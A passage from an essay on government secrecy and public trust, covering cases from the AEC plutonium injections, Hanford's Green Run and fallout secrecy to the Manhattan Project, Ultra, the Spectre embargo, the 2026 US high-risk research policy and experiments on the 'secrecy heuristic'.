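Officials' earlier private decisions also became a problem. In May 2021 Fauci told the Senate that the NIH had never funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Such research gives a germ new or stronger abilities, and the dispute over his statement was largely about which definition to use. NIH staff had decided in 2016 that the Wuhan work could go ahead despite the funding pause. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes that review as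 informal and says that committee members relied on assumptions. The group is a critic of the research, but the NIH had not published its own reasons, which might have answered the criticism.

In 2024 a House committee released emails in which David Morens, an adviser to Fauci, described ways to keep messages out of reach of records requests. This was worse for the agency than keeping a grant review confidential, because Morens was evading a law meant to let the public check on officials. The dispute continued in July 2026, when Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions from a Senate committee, citing the constitutional right against self-incrimination, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). Neither Fauci's refusal to answer nor Morens's emails are evidence about where the virus came from.

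Chinese secrecy does not settle the matter either, because officials would have had reason to hide a laboratory accident but also had reason to hide an illegal wildlife trade. *Gain of Fiction* argues that they tried to conceal the presence of trafficked animals at the market. An institute in the same city as the outbreak would have attracted suspicion whatever American scientists had disclosed. But the withheld records made that suspicion harder to dispel, because each new document gave people reason to wonder what else was missing.

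### American rules since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might make germs more dangerous until a new policy replaced the 2024 rules. The NIH suspended 40 projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the later policy, says about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The order's deadlines for a new policy passed in 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) the delay was very disappointing.

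The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a germ more transmissible or recreate an extinct one, if they could have serious consequences for society. The consequences it lists include an information hazard, so officials can stop an experiment before it produces a paper they might want to censor. The NSABB had urged this kind of early review in 2012, because no good options remain once a scientist has written up a dangerous result.

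The policy also replaces closed review at HHS with a single review body for the whole government, which agencies were supposed to set up by mid-October. The body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations. This is more open than HHS was in 2019, but the policy does not specify that the names must go to the public or that the yearly report must give reasons. The report may also leave out confidential business information and anything that might compromise national security, and HHS relied on a similar exemption to withhold its reviews.

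A published rule can still be unclear. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would hinder work on infectious diseases, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. If the categories stay this vague, scientists will learn what the rule means only from the review body's decisions, and they would learn little from a yearly list of recommendations without reasons.

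The government has been more willing to open review at the local level. In August the NIH (2026) proposed that every institution it funds for work with biohazards list the current members of its biosafety committee on its website. This would let people who live near a university laboratory look up who reviews its experiments.

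## Radiation experiments and fallout hidden by the US nuclear program

During the 1940s and 1950s, people who lived near an American nuclear plant or test site could not find out how much radioactive material it was putting into their air and milk. Doctors working for the same program secretly injected hospital patients with plutonium. Much of the program needed secrecy because the Soviet Union was trying to copy the bomb, but officials also withheld information to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, a reason they put in writing in 1947.

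### Information that is secret from its creation

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the nuclear program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also created the category of "restricted data", which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material such as plutonium and using it to generate power. Anyone who revealed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

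Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is "born classified", as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*. It is secret even if a private scientist with no government ties produces it, and it stays secret until the government releases it. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the law would have restricted only technical applications and left basic science free. Legislators found it hard to draw that line, and in early 1946 news of Soviet spying pushed them toward strict control.

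The definition does not mention medicine or pollution, but it applied to information about both. A foreign analyst who knew how much radioactivity a plant released could estimate how much plutonium it made, so pollution figures could count as production data. The law also kept any report about plutonium secret by default, with no justification required, until someone approved its release. The act let the AEC publish anything that would not harm "the common defense and security", and the agency soon added its own criteria for release.

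### The plutonium injections

By 1945 many workers were handling plutonium, and their doctors needed to estimate from urine and feces how much had stayed in a worker's body. To learn how to do this, researchers injected 18 patients with known amounts between April 1945 and July 1947, at hospitals in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The fullest account of the plutonium injections is the *ACHRE Report* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a panel appointed by President Clinton. The committee found that no patient stood to benefit from the injections and that probably none had knowingly agreed to such an experiment. At Oak Ridge, researchers injected Ebb Cade, an apparently healthy construction worker hospitalized after a car accident. Researchers elsewhere mostly chose people with terminal or serious chronic illnesses,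 partly because cancer from the plutonium would take ten or twenty years to develop. But some of the diagnoses were wrong, and a few patients lived for more than twenty years. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed any of them, and it acknowledged that the results still help to protect nuclear workers.

In December 1946 an Army medical officer, Hymer Friedell, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because the existing rules allowed it. The AEC took over the nuclear program the following month and stopped the release. According to a document the committee found at Oak Ridge, an AEC officer warned that the report could bring "a devastating lawsuit" unless the patients had signed the necessary papers.

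Colonel O. G. Haywood set the general policy in a memorandum to H. A. Fidler at Oak Ridge on April 17, 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission was to release nothing about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and such papers were to be classified as secret (quoted in *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy*, *Deseret News*, 1994).

The memorandum was a secret rule that determined what patients could learn about their own bodies and whether they could go to court. It was also unusually frank, because the only benefit of secrecy Haywood named was that the AEC would escape criticism and liability, whereas governments generally defend secrecy by pointing to an enemy. That July, two division directors at Argonne National Laboratory thought releasing the reports would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused to release them.

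That same year the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that future experiments on patients offer some hope of helping them, and by November he also required the patients' informed consent in writing. But the AEC barely circulated the letters setting out these rules, and it used the same rules to decide which past experiments it could reveal. Experiments that violated them had to stay secret, so the patients with the best reason to complain were the least likely to find out.

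The main scientific report on the injections was closed to the public until 1971. In 1973, when AEC researchers wanted to examine survivors and exhume the dead, officials told relatives that the work concerned the patients' past medical treatment. The government had announced the existence of plutonium in 1945, so the lie was not needed to keep it secret and protected only the agency.

Being honest would have done the program little harm. Wartime researchers might have had to conceal the name of the substance, as the committee accepted, but they could still have asked for volunteers. Some people later wrote to the AEC to volunteer for radiation research.

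### The Green Run

In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to learn to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. On the night of December 2, it had Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State, release a test plume. Hanford made plutonium in reactors and then dissolved the used fuel to extract it, which let radioactive iodine escape up a tall stack. Iodine-131 is dangerous because it collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children who drink milk from cows that have grazed on contaminated grass.

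Hanford usually let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days first. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the fraction left after t days is

(1/2)^(t/8)

Fuel normally cooled for about 90 days, which left about one part in 2,400 of its radioactive iodine. The Green Run, named for its uncooled or "green" fuel, used fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still held a quarter of its iodine, about 600 times as much as usual. The operators also switched off scrubbers that normally removed an estimated 90% of the iodine, which increased the release another tenfold.

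The committee used an estimate that about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, though a later reanalysis, *Green Run*, put the figure at about 11,000. The weather then trapped the plume near the ground. Readings on plants reached 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, judged the risk "negligible" but reported that his safety staff would resist another such release.

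The committee agreed that the Green Run's health effects were quite limited, and it accepted that the Air Force had to hide the test's purpose, since the Soviet Union could have learned to mask its emissions. But it pointed out that the government can warn people of a risk while keeping a project's purpose and methods secret, as it often did for atomic bomb tests. At Hanford, an unexplained warning might have aroused the curiosity the Air Force wanted to avoid, and the committee did not feel qualified to settle the matter. It looked for evidence that the test had been useful and found very little. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work omit the test.

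The secrecy about Hanford's everyday pollution is harder to defend. From 1944 to 1947 the plant released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, more than eighty times as much as the Green Run. In 1946 Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, toured local farms posing as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture". While security agents distracted the farmers, he held a radiation detector to their animals' throats. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Officials gave the public no figures and no warning, partly because the figures might reveal how much plutonium Hanford made and partly because the news would look bad. An official who cared mainly about avoiding bad publicity could always cite the need to keep plutonium production secret.

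### Assurances about fallout

Fallout from bomb tests put far more people at risk. Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC exploded about 100 nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada, usually when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and toward the small towns of eastern Nevada and southern Utah. According to a 1997 National Cancer Institute study, the Nevada tests released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, nearly 20,000 times as much as the Green Run.

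The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) couldn't hide its nuclear explosions, which people drove out to watch, but it hid how dangerous they might be. In 1957 it told residents in a booklet, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." That October, after a fire at the Windscale reactor, British officials threw away the milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. The AEC could have advised families to use powdered milk for a few weeks after each test, until the radioactive iodine decayed. It did give film manufacturers advance notice of where fallout was likely, because Kodak had complained that radioactive packaging was fogging its film.

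In the spring of 1953, about 4,400 sheep died after grazing near the test site. The AEC blamed malnutrition, and the ranchers lost their lawsuit in 1956. In 1982, the judge who had ruled against them found that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court overturned that ruling. The motives Haywood had listed in 1947 also persisted. When the Public Health Service planned studies of leukemia and thyroid disease in Utah in 1965, an AEC manager warned that the studies might lead to adverse public reaction and lawsuits, and might jeopardize the tests.

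Many of the AEC's scientists sincerely believed that small doses did no harm, and they were slow to understand how much iodine reached children through milk. The commissioners also thought that delaying the tests would leave the country weaker than the Soviet Union. But telling people the truth would probably have meant a more expensive program with more tests in the Pacific or underground, and the AEC moved its tests underground anyway after the treaty of 1963. A later panel used the National Cancer Institute's doses to estimate that the fallout would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, which is usually curable. The AEC could have prevented some of those cases without revealing anything about how the bombs worked.

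### How the records came out

Most of these secrets came out slowly. Congressional hearings in 1979 made public the AEC's internal discussions of fallout. In February 1986 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the weapons program, released 19,000 pages about Hanford's early years in response to requests from activists. Reporters and citizens found references to the Green Run in them. That October, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), a staff report of the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described the plutonium injections and many other experiments, but it attracted little attention.

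In November 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome told almost the same story in *The Albuquerque Tribune*, and this time it became a national scandal. The main difference was that she named five of the plutonium patients, whom earlier accounts had identified only by codes such as CAL-3. She had spent six years identifying them. CAL-3 was Elmer Allen, a railroad porter who had died two years earlier.

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was already planning to open the department's files. In December 1993 she disclosed 204 secret underground nuclear tests and said the radiation experiments had appalled her. Her openness initiative also harmed security, though nobody has shown how much. In 1998 Congress ordered a new review of declassified files because agencies had mistakenly left some nuclear weapon data in them.

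The initiative did not quickly restore trust. In 1993, investigators knew of 13 secret releases of radiation, but further searching raised the number to several hundred. Witnesses told the committee they wondered what else the government had not told them. The psychologist Paul Slovic had found that people lose trust in nuclear managers more easily than they gain it.

### What the committee concluded

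The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which finished its work in October 1995, judged that most of the injections had been unethical. It also found that the AEC had hidden them to protect its public image and avoid legal liability, while publicly declaring that secrecy should serve only national security. This contradiction also damages trust in legitimate secrets, because people who know that officials have used security labels to avoid embarrassment cannot tell which labels are genuine.

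The committee also concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the original secrecy and the government's later lack of candor (quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). This is plausible for the Green Run and most of the plutonium patients. It should not be applied to the whole nuclear program, because the committee's mandate excluded fallout from bomb tests, which did by far the most physical harm.

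Since at least 1972, presidents have forbidden officials to classify information merely to prevent embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce. Aftergood (2013) argues in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* that the rules let officials classify information if they reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, but define "damage" only as harm. Self-interest can easily influence such a loosely defined judgment. The committee also found that officials often withheld information without classifying it. In the early 1950s, they told researchers that certain information was not secret but should still be kept from the press and the public.

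### Apology and compensation

Clinton apologized for the experiments the day he received the committee's report, but the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial came within hours and dominated the news. The committee had recommended compensation where officials had kept an experiment secret to avoid embarrassment or liability, and so prevented people from seeking redress. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people it had injected with plutonium or uranium. The families did not have to prove that the radiation had made anyone ill.

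People exposed to fallout sued the government, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled that the AEC had been negligent in failing to warn them. An appeals court reversed the ruling because the law protects the government from lawsuits over its policy choices. Congress responded in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which included a formal apology. The act offered fixed payments of $50,000 to $100,000 to uranium workers, people at the test sites and "downwinders" (people who had lived where the fallout came down) who later developed certain diseases. By 2024 the government had paid $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 people, according to Cronkite News' *Navajo Nation rallies at U.S. Capitol for radiation compensation* (2024).

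The radiation compensation program closed to new claims in June 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025. The new law covers more places, including communities near waste from the Manhattan Project, and pays downwinders $100,000. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 02/26/2026* (2026) shows only 1,946 claims approved by late February. By November 17, the department had approved more than 14,000 of over 67,000 claims, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026). WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) reports that nearly 50,000 were still pending in October. At the average pace since February, the department would need about three years to decide them all, although it has been speeding up.

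Claimants under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) must apply by December 31, 2027 (Lerew, *What Happens if You Miss the RECA Filing Deadline?*, 2026). A bipartisan bill introduced in August would cover more communities and extend the program by 15 years (Exchange Monitor, *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program*, 2026).

Most of this money compensates people for radiation exposure, and the government would have owed it even if it had been completely open. Secrecy mainly delayed the compensation. Fallout victims waited almost thirty years after the last above-ground test for a compensation law, and many died before it passed.

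### Distrust at Hanford

The old secrecy hurt the Department of Energy most directly by making people near Hanford stop believing what it told them about their health. In 1995 the committee predicted that residents would reject a federally funded study of thyroid disease "no matter how impeccably conducted". The study's researchers examined more than 3,400 people who had been children near Hanford. Many residents were furious when the researchers announced in 1999 that participants with higher estimated doses had no more thyroid disease than the others.

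They were partly justified. Reviewers from the National Academies thought the study was well designed but said the researchers had overstated the certainty of its result to the public. Even so, people who might have taken some comfort from the study could not, because they had learned to distrust its sponsor. Hanford residents' lawsuits against the companies that had run the plant lasted from 1990 until 2015.

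### The search for a nuclear waste site

The department also had to find a place to bury highly radioactive waste, including used fuel from power plants. In 1993 a task force of its advisory board, led by the political scientist Todd La Porte, reported that the public widely distrusted the department's handling of waste. The task force considered this distrust a reasonable response to the department's record and thought better publicity would not fix it. It urged officials to involve communities early, keep their commitments and admit mistakes, and warned that rebuilding trust would take many years.

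Its pessimism proved justified. In 1987 Congress had directed the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, next to the old bomb test site. The department was supposed to start taking waste from power companies in 1998, but Nevada fought the project for decades. The Obama administration abandoned it in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion. The country still has no permanent site for used fuel, and courts have made taxpayers pay the power companies more than $10 billion in damages.

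Nevada's opposition to a nuclear waste site probably had more important causes than the secrecy of the 1950s. In 1975, after residents had already lived through the fallout, the state's legislature asked for a waste site at the test range. Opposition hardened after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, and again when Congress singled out Nevada, a small state with no nuclear power plants, to take other states' waste. The disclosures about fallout came in the same period, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other causes.

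It is also hard to tell how much secrecy contributed to opposition in Washington State. In November 1986, more than 80% of its voters backed the state's fight against putting the national waste site at Hanford. The Green Run had become public that year, but the Chernobyl reactor had also exploded in April, and few people want a waste dump nearby. Private companies with no history of secret experiments have also failed to open storage sites in Utah and New Mexico.

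The department has opened one deep burial site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant near Carlsbad, New Mexico, which has accepted waste from the weapons program since 1999. Carlsbad had been losing jobs in its potash mines and wanted the plant. New Mexico also had its own group of scientists, funded by the department, who checked the department's work and published their findings.

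## Secrets that drew little protest when revealed

Cases in which a revealed secret reduced trust in the government don't show that secrecy did the damage. The NSA's phone records program, the weakened random-number standard and the plutonium injections are all such cases. If 100 secrets come out and 10 cause a scandal, someone who studies only those 10 will find secrecy in every case and miss the 90 secrets that caused none.

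Secrets that drew little protest are harder to find, because journalists and historians have less reason to write about them. Three cases are well documented: the American atomic bomb project, British codebreaking in the Second World War, and the computer industry's practice of hiding security flaws until it can fix them.

### Hiding the atomic bomb from Congress

At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb would cost about $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes a letter in which Bush warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, and only a handful of legislators knew what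 the money was for. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress passed $800 million of it in 1944 in an innocuous clause that only eight members recognized.

Other members of Congress could tell that something was going on. In the memorandum *Manhattan district*, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) described "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The project employed 120,000 people, and voters had passed on rumors of waste. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman inspect the plutonium plant in Washington State, and Representative Albert Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and to let a few trusted members visit the main sites. Engel and four colleagues toured the Oak Ridge plant that May. The project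 had become a shallow secret to these members, who used what little they knew to win small concessions, but it was still a deep secret to the public.

Officials hid the Manhattan Project more successfully from Congress than from the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. Officials also opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

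### The Smyth Report

Officials began planning what to reveal more than a year before they had a bomb. In March 1944 they asked the physicist Henry Smyth to write a technical history of the project. In a letter that September, quoted by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, Bush and the chemist James Conant told the secretary of war that it would be "essential to release to the public information about these bombs" after their first use. President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, in a statement reproduced in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*. He said the government would normally publish everything, but would withhold the production methods while it looked for ways to protect the world from sudden destruction.

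Six days later, the government released Smyth's history, according to the Nuclear Museum. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely "only if they are informed". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, instead wanted to limit what people revealed, because about 500,000 had worked on the bomb and he expected many to start talking. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, explains that they could discuss anything in the history but had to assume that everything else was still secret. The censors allowed only facts that were already known, fairly obvious or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs".

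The British government thought the Smyth Report gave away too much. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth replied that the explosion had revealed the most important fact, that a bomb could be made. He doubted that delaying other countries' programs by a few months, or even a year or two, would have mattered much. He also argued that Congress could hardly have debated civilian control of atomic energy in 1946 without the information he had published. Smyth was defending his own work, but his point about Congress is hard to dispute.

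Most Americans approved of the atomic bomb in August 1945. Gallup found that month that 85% favored using it on Japanese cities and 10% opposed it (Gallup 2005), and that 69% thought developing it was a good thing. But neither question mentioned secrecy, and people were judging a weapon that seemed to have just ended the war. The question closest to the issue of secrecy came in October, when 71% wanted the United States to keep the secret of making bombs and 17% wanted to put it under United Nations control (Jackson 1946, *The Quarter's Polls*). Only 22% thought the country could keep the secret. These answers show support for keeping secrets from foreign governments, but they don't show whether people approved of keeping them from Congress.

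Jack Madigan, an adviser to Patterson, reportedly predicted that nobody would investigate anything if the bomb worked, but that Congress would investigate nothing else if it failed.

### Wartime codebreaking

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages enciphered on Enigma machines. In July 1945 the government's senior intelligence committee decided that the existence of this intelligence, known as Ultra, "should NEVER be disclosed". *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) explains that Britain wanted to use the same methods on future enemies. It adds that the codebreakers feared Germans would claim they had not been fairly beaten, and would revive the kind of betrayal myth that had helped fascist parties after 1918.

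Officials protected the secret of Ultra by deliberately making accounts of the war misleading, and the public read these accounts for almost thirty years. Officials told the official war historians about Ultra and ordered them to write as if it had not existed. They also screened generals' memoirs and persuaded Winston Churchill to paraphrase the telegrams in his history of the war so that the originals would not help Soviet codebreakers.

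In 1974 F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer who had overseen the distribution of Ultra, described it in *The Ultra Secret*. The government was already planning to release some of the records and did not prosecute him. Deutsch wrote in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* that the book caused a more sweeping sensation than any earlier historical revelation, because historians had to reconsider much of what they had written about the war. The codebreakers became national heroes. In 2011 the Queen called the surviving veterans "history-shapers" (*A speech by The Queen at Bletchley Park*). A royal speech does not measure public opinion, but a comparable tribute to the people who ran the phone records program would be hard to find.

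The accusation that the secret had cost lives did cause anger. Winterbotham wrote that Churchill had known from Ultra that German bombers would attack Coventry in November 1940 and had not warned the city for fear of revealing the source. Historians later found from the records that Ultra had pointed to a large raid but had not identified Coventry in time. If the accusation had been true, the public might remember Ultra differently.

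The secrecy did harm some people. Kahn (1974), reviewing Winterbotham's book, suggested that Britain had sold captured Enigma machines to newly independent countries after the war, presumably so that it could read their messages. He offered no proof, but these governments would have had good reason to object. The engineers who built Colossus, an early electronic computer used against another German cipher, went without recognition for decades. Ward (2013) recounts in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* that officials had most of the machines broken up and the designs burned. Details stayed secret until 2000, according to The Record.

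### Software flaws and the Spectre embargo

Someone who finds a security flaw in a computer product usually tells the manufacturer privately and waits for a fix before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, normally has a deadline so that the manufacturer cannot ignore the problem. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, generally allows 90 days.

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in how modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them in advance. This leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, which a malicious program could use to read passwords and other protected data. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and other researchers found it independently. Because nearly every computer was at risk and operating systems needed major changes,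 the companies agreed to keep the flaws secret for more than seven months, until January 9, 2018.

The companies almost kept the flaws secret until the planned date. The Linux operating system's code is public, so in December outsiders noticed its developers rushing through a large, poorly explained change. *The Register*, a technology news site, worked out the rough nature of the flaw and published a story on January 2. The companies announced everything the next day, six days early. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaws before then.

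Most complaints were about who had been left out. Intel had told large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government's computer emergency team. Members of Congress pointed out that the Chinese government might therefore have learned of the flaws first. Smaller cloud companies had to protect their customers with almost no preparation, and the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, received no warning. Linux developers complained that Intel had kept them from working together on the repair. Intel also had to withdraw some of its first updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

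Few critics thought Horn should have published in June. Intel faced lawsuits and letters from Congress, but its revenue reached a record in 2018. Customers could not easily replace their processors, so Intel's sales are poor evidence that they trusted the company.

### A published rule for keeping flaws

Intelligence agencies also find software flaws, and sometimes keep them secret so they can use them to break into foreign computers. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Unknown hackers published the tool in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organizations that had not installed Microsoft's patch.

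In November 2017 the White House published a charter for deciding which security flaws to keep secret. The government had used such a process since 2010, but it released an earlier version only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued, and then only with redactions. Under the charter, representatives of civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury sit with the NSA and the CIA. They consider how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. Each year they must reconsider every flaw they have kept secret.

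The charter makes the rule public but keeps individual flaws secret as operational detail. The NSA had no such public rule for weakening encryption standards. However, the charter exempts some flaws that agencies obtain under agreements with contractors or foreign governments, and outsiders cannot check how officials apply it. When the government first released figures, it said that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept secret.

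### When publicity helps the defenders

The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, modeled when a government should release information that terrorists could also use. For a known weak point, they identify two opposing effects. Attackers become more likely to know about the weakness, but defenders become better able to protect it. If k is the chance that attackers know of the weakness and s is the chance that an attack on it succeeds, then, leaving aside political costs, release reduces the risk when

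k₁ × s₁ < k₀ × s₀

where 0 stands for secrecy and 1 for release. Suppose that attackers have an 80% chance of knowing already, and that publicity makes them certain to know but cuts their chance of success from 50% to 30%. The risk falls from 40% to 30%. If they had only a 10% chance of knowing beforehand, the same release would raise the risk from 5% to 30%. With several targets the sum is more complicated, because better defenses at one may send the attackers to another.

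Publishing general information, such as technical data that might reveal unknown weaknesses, speeds up the search for those weaknesses by both attackers and defenders. The public gains if defenders find and fix problems before attackers can exploit them. Shapiro and Siegel think this is usually the case with terrorism, because small underground groups have few analysts. For example, researchers used published data on fingerprint scanners to show that terrorists could get past American border checks by spoiling their prints, and that scanning more fingers would largely solve the problem. Publicity can also shame a company into acting. Power companies became serious about stockpiling spare transformers only after many articles about the danger.

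Under the model, a temporary embargo on a software flaw makes sense. Until a fix exists, publishing the flaw shows attackers how to exploit it and gives most users no way to stop them. Once a fix exists, users need to know to install it. The model also assumes that the government wants only to protect the public, so it doesn't support officials like those at the AEC who kept secrets to avoid lawsuits.

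Shapiro and Siegel doubt that officials know which experts to share a secret with, though selective sharing seems to combine the benefits of secrecy and disclosure. Intel left out people who needed the information, even though it knew its industry far better than most officials know theirs.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never had access to classified documents, but had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear arms.

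The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats weapon designs as secret even when a private citizen produces them. In March Judge Robert Warren blocked the article's publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war, while wrongly ruling for the government would restrict the press. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, supported the government.

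Public disclosures then undermined the government's case. In May a researcher working with the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

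By going to court, officials made the secret harder to keep. Amateurs often publish wrong ideas about bombs, and a foreign government would have had trouble telling whether Morland's were any better, but the lawsuit showed that they were worth taking seriously. It also drew national attention to the subject and provoked Hansen into writing his letter. Officials censored parts of court statements that discussed a published encyclopedia article, which gave people reason to doubt that other "secret" labels protected anything. Because the government withdrew, no appeals court decided whether it could constitutionally use the act to stop a private writer.

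The government had a reasonable argument against publication. Someone who collects scattered facts into a correct explanation saves a foreign weapons program some work, and publishing a bomb design does not help anyone defend against the bomb. By Shapiro and Siegel's reasoning, the strongest argument for publication was that capable governments could probably work out the design already. Groves had handled this problem better in 1945, when he released the physics that other countries' scientists knew or would soon discover and concentrated on protecting the engineering.

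### What might explain the quiet reception

Several obvious explanations for a quiet reception fail in at least one case. The public admired the codebreaking even though its secrecy had no time limit or published rule, and a retired officer revealed it before officials had carried out their own plans to do so. These safeguards are therefore not necessary, and neither is a war, since the Spectre embargo took place in peacetime. War and the passage of time are also not enough to prevent a scandal. The nuclear program began injecting patients with plutonium during the same war as the codebreaking, and the injections caused a scandal when they drew public attention almost fifty years later.

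The three secrets that drew little protest had two things in common. Each helped to achieve something that most people wanted, and few of the people judging it thought it had harmed them. The victims of the atomic bombs, for example, were Japanese and had no vote in American elections. Because all three cases had both features, comparing them cannot separate the effect of success from the effect of having few victims at home. A failed bomb project that wasted $2 billion without hurting anyone would be a useful comparison.

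The effects of planning are just as hard to isolate. The Smyth Report came out in the week the bomb appeared to be winning the war, so nobody can say how much its openness contributed to the public's approval. Coordinated disclosure has both a deadline and widely known customs, and either could be the reason people accept it. The Spectre embargo lasted more than twice Project Zero's usual limit, yet critics objected more to who was told than to its length. This is slight evidence that people care more about fair access than about the exact deadline.

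When officials create a secret, they can set a deadline, a public rule or a planned release, but they cannot guarantee that the project will succeed. Bush could not have known in 1942 that the bomb would work, and if it had failed, he would have had to explain to Congress why he had advised the president not to ask openly for the money.

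## Surveys and experiments on secrecy and public trust

The atomic bomb and wartime codebreaking both succeeded and harmed few people at home, so these cases do not show whether the success or the limited harm made their secrecy acceptable. Experiments can separate such causes. Researchers randomly assign readers to versions of a short story, called a vignette, that differ in one respect, such as whether the government kept an operation secret. If the groups then answer differently, the change in the story is the likely reason. Like polls, these experiments measure only sociological legitimacy.

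### The effect of a "secret" label

People think more highly of information when they believe it was secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) demonstrated this rule of thumb in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, a New York Times article by two of the researchers, describes the other experiments. In the second, participants read two real government papers from 1995 that disagreed about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers said that one paper had once been classified and the other had always been public, but they chose at random which paper to call classified. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was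 more accurate and better reasoned. In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it as more useful and accurate, and thought the National Security Council had made a wiser decision.

This helps officials who ask the public to trust a decision based on evidence they cannot show. It could also affect delegated oversight, since legislators may be too easily impressed by classified briefings, but the experiments did not test legislators. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two further survey experiments that governments can also gain from partial secrecy. When unnamed officials talk about a military action, people infer that it is going well and support it more.

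The secrecy heuristic experiments used old, harmless documents that had already been released. No participant learned that the government had hidden something that affected them. Someone can also think a secret memo is accurate and still believe the public should have seen it.

### Secrecy and success in foreign operations

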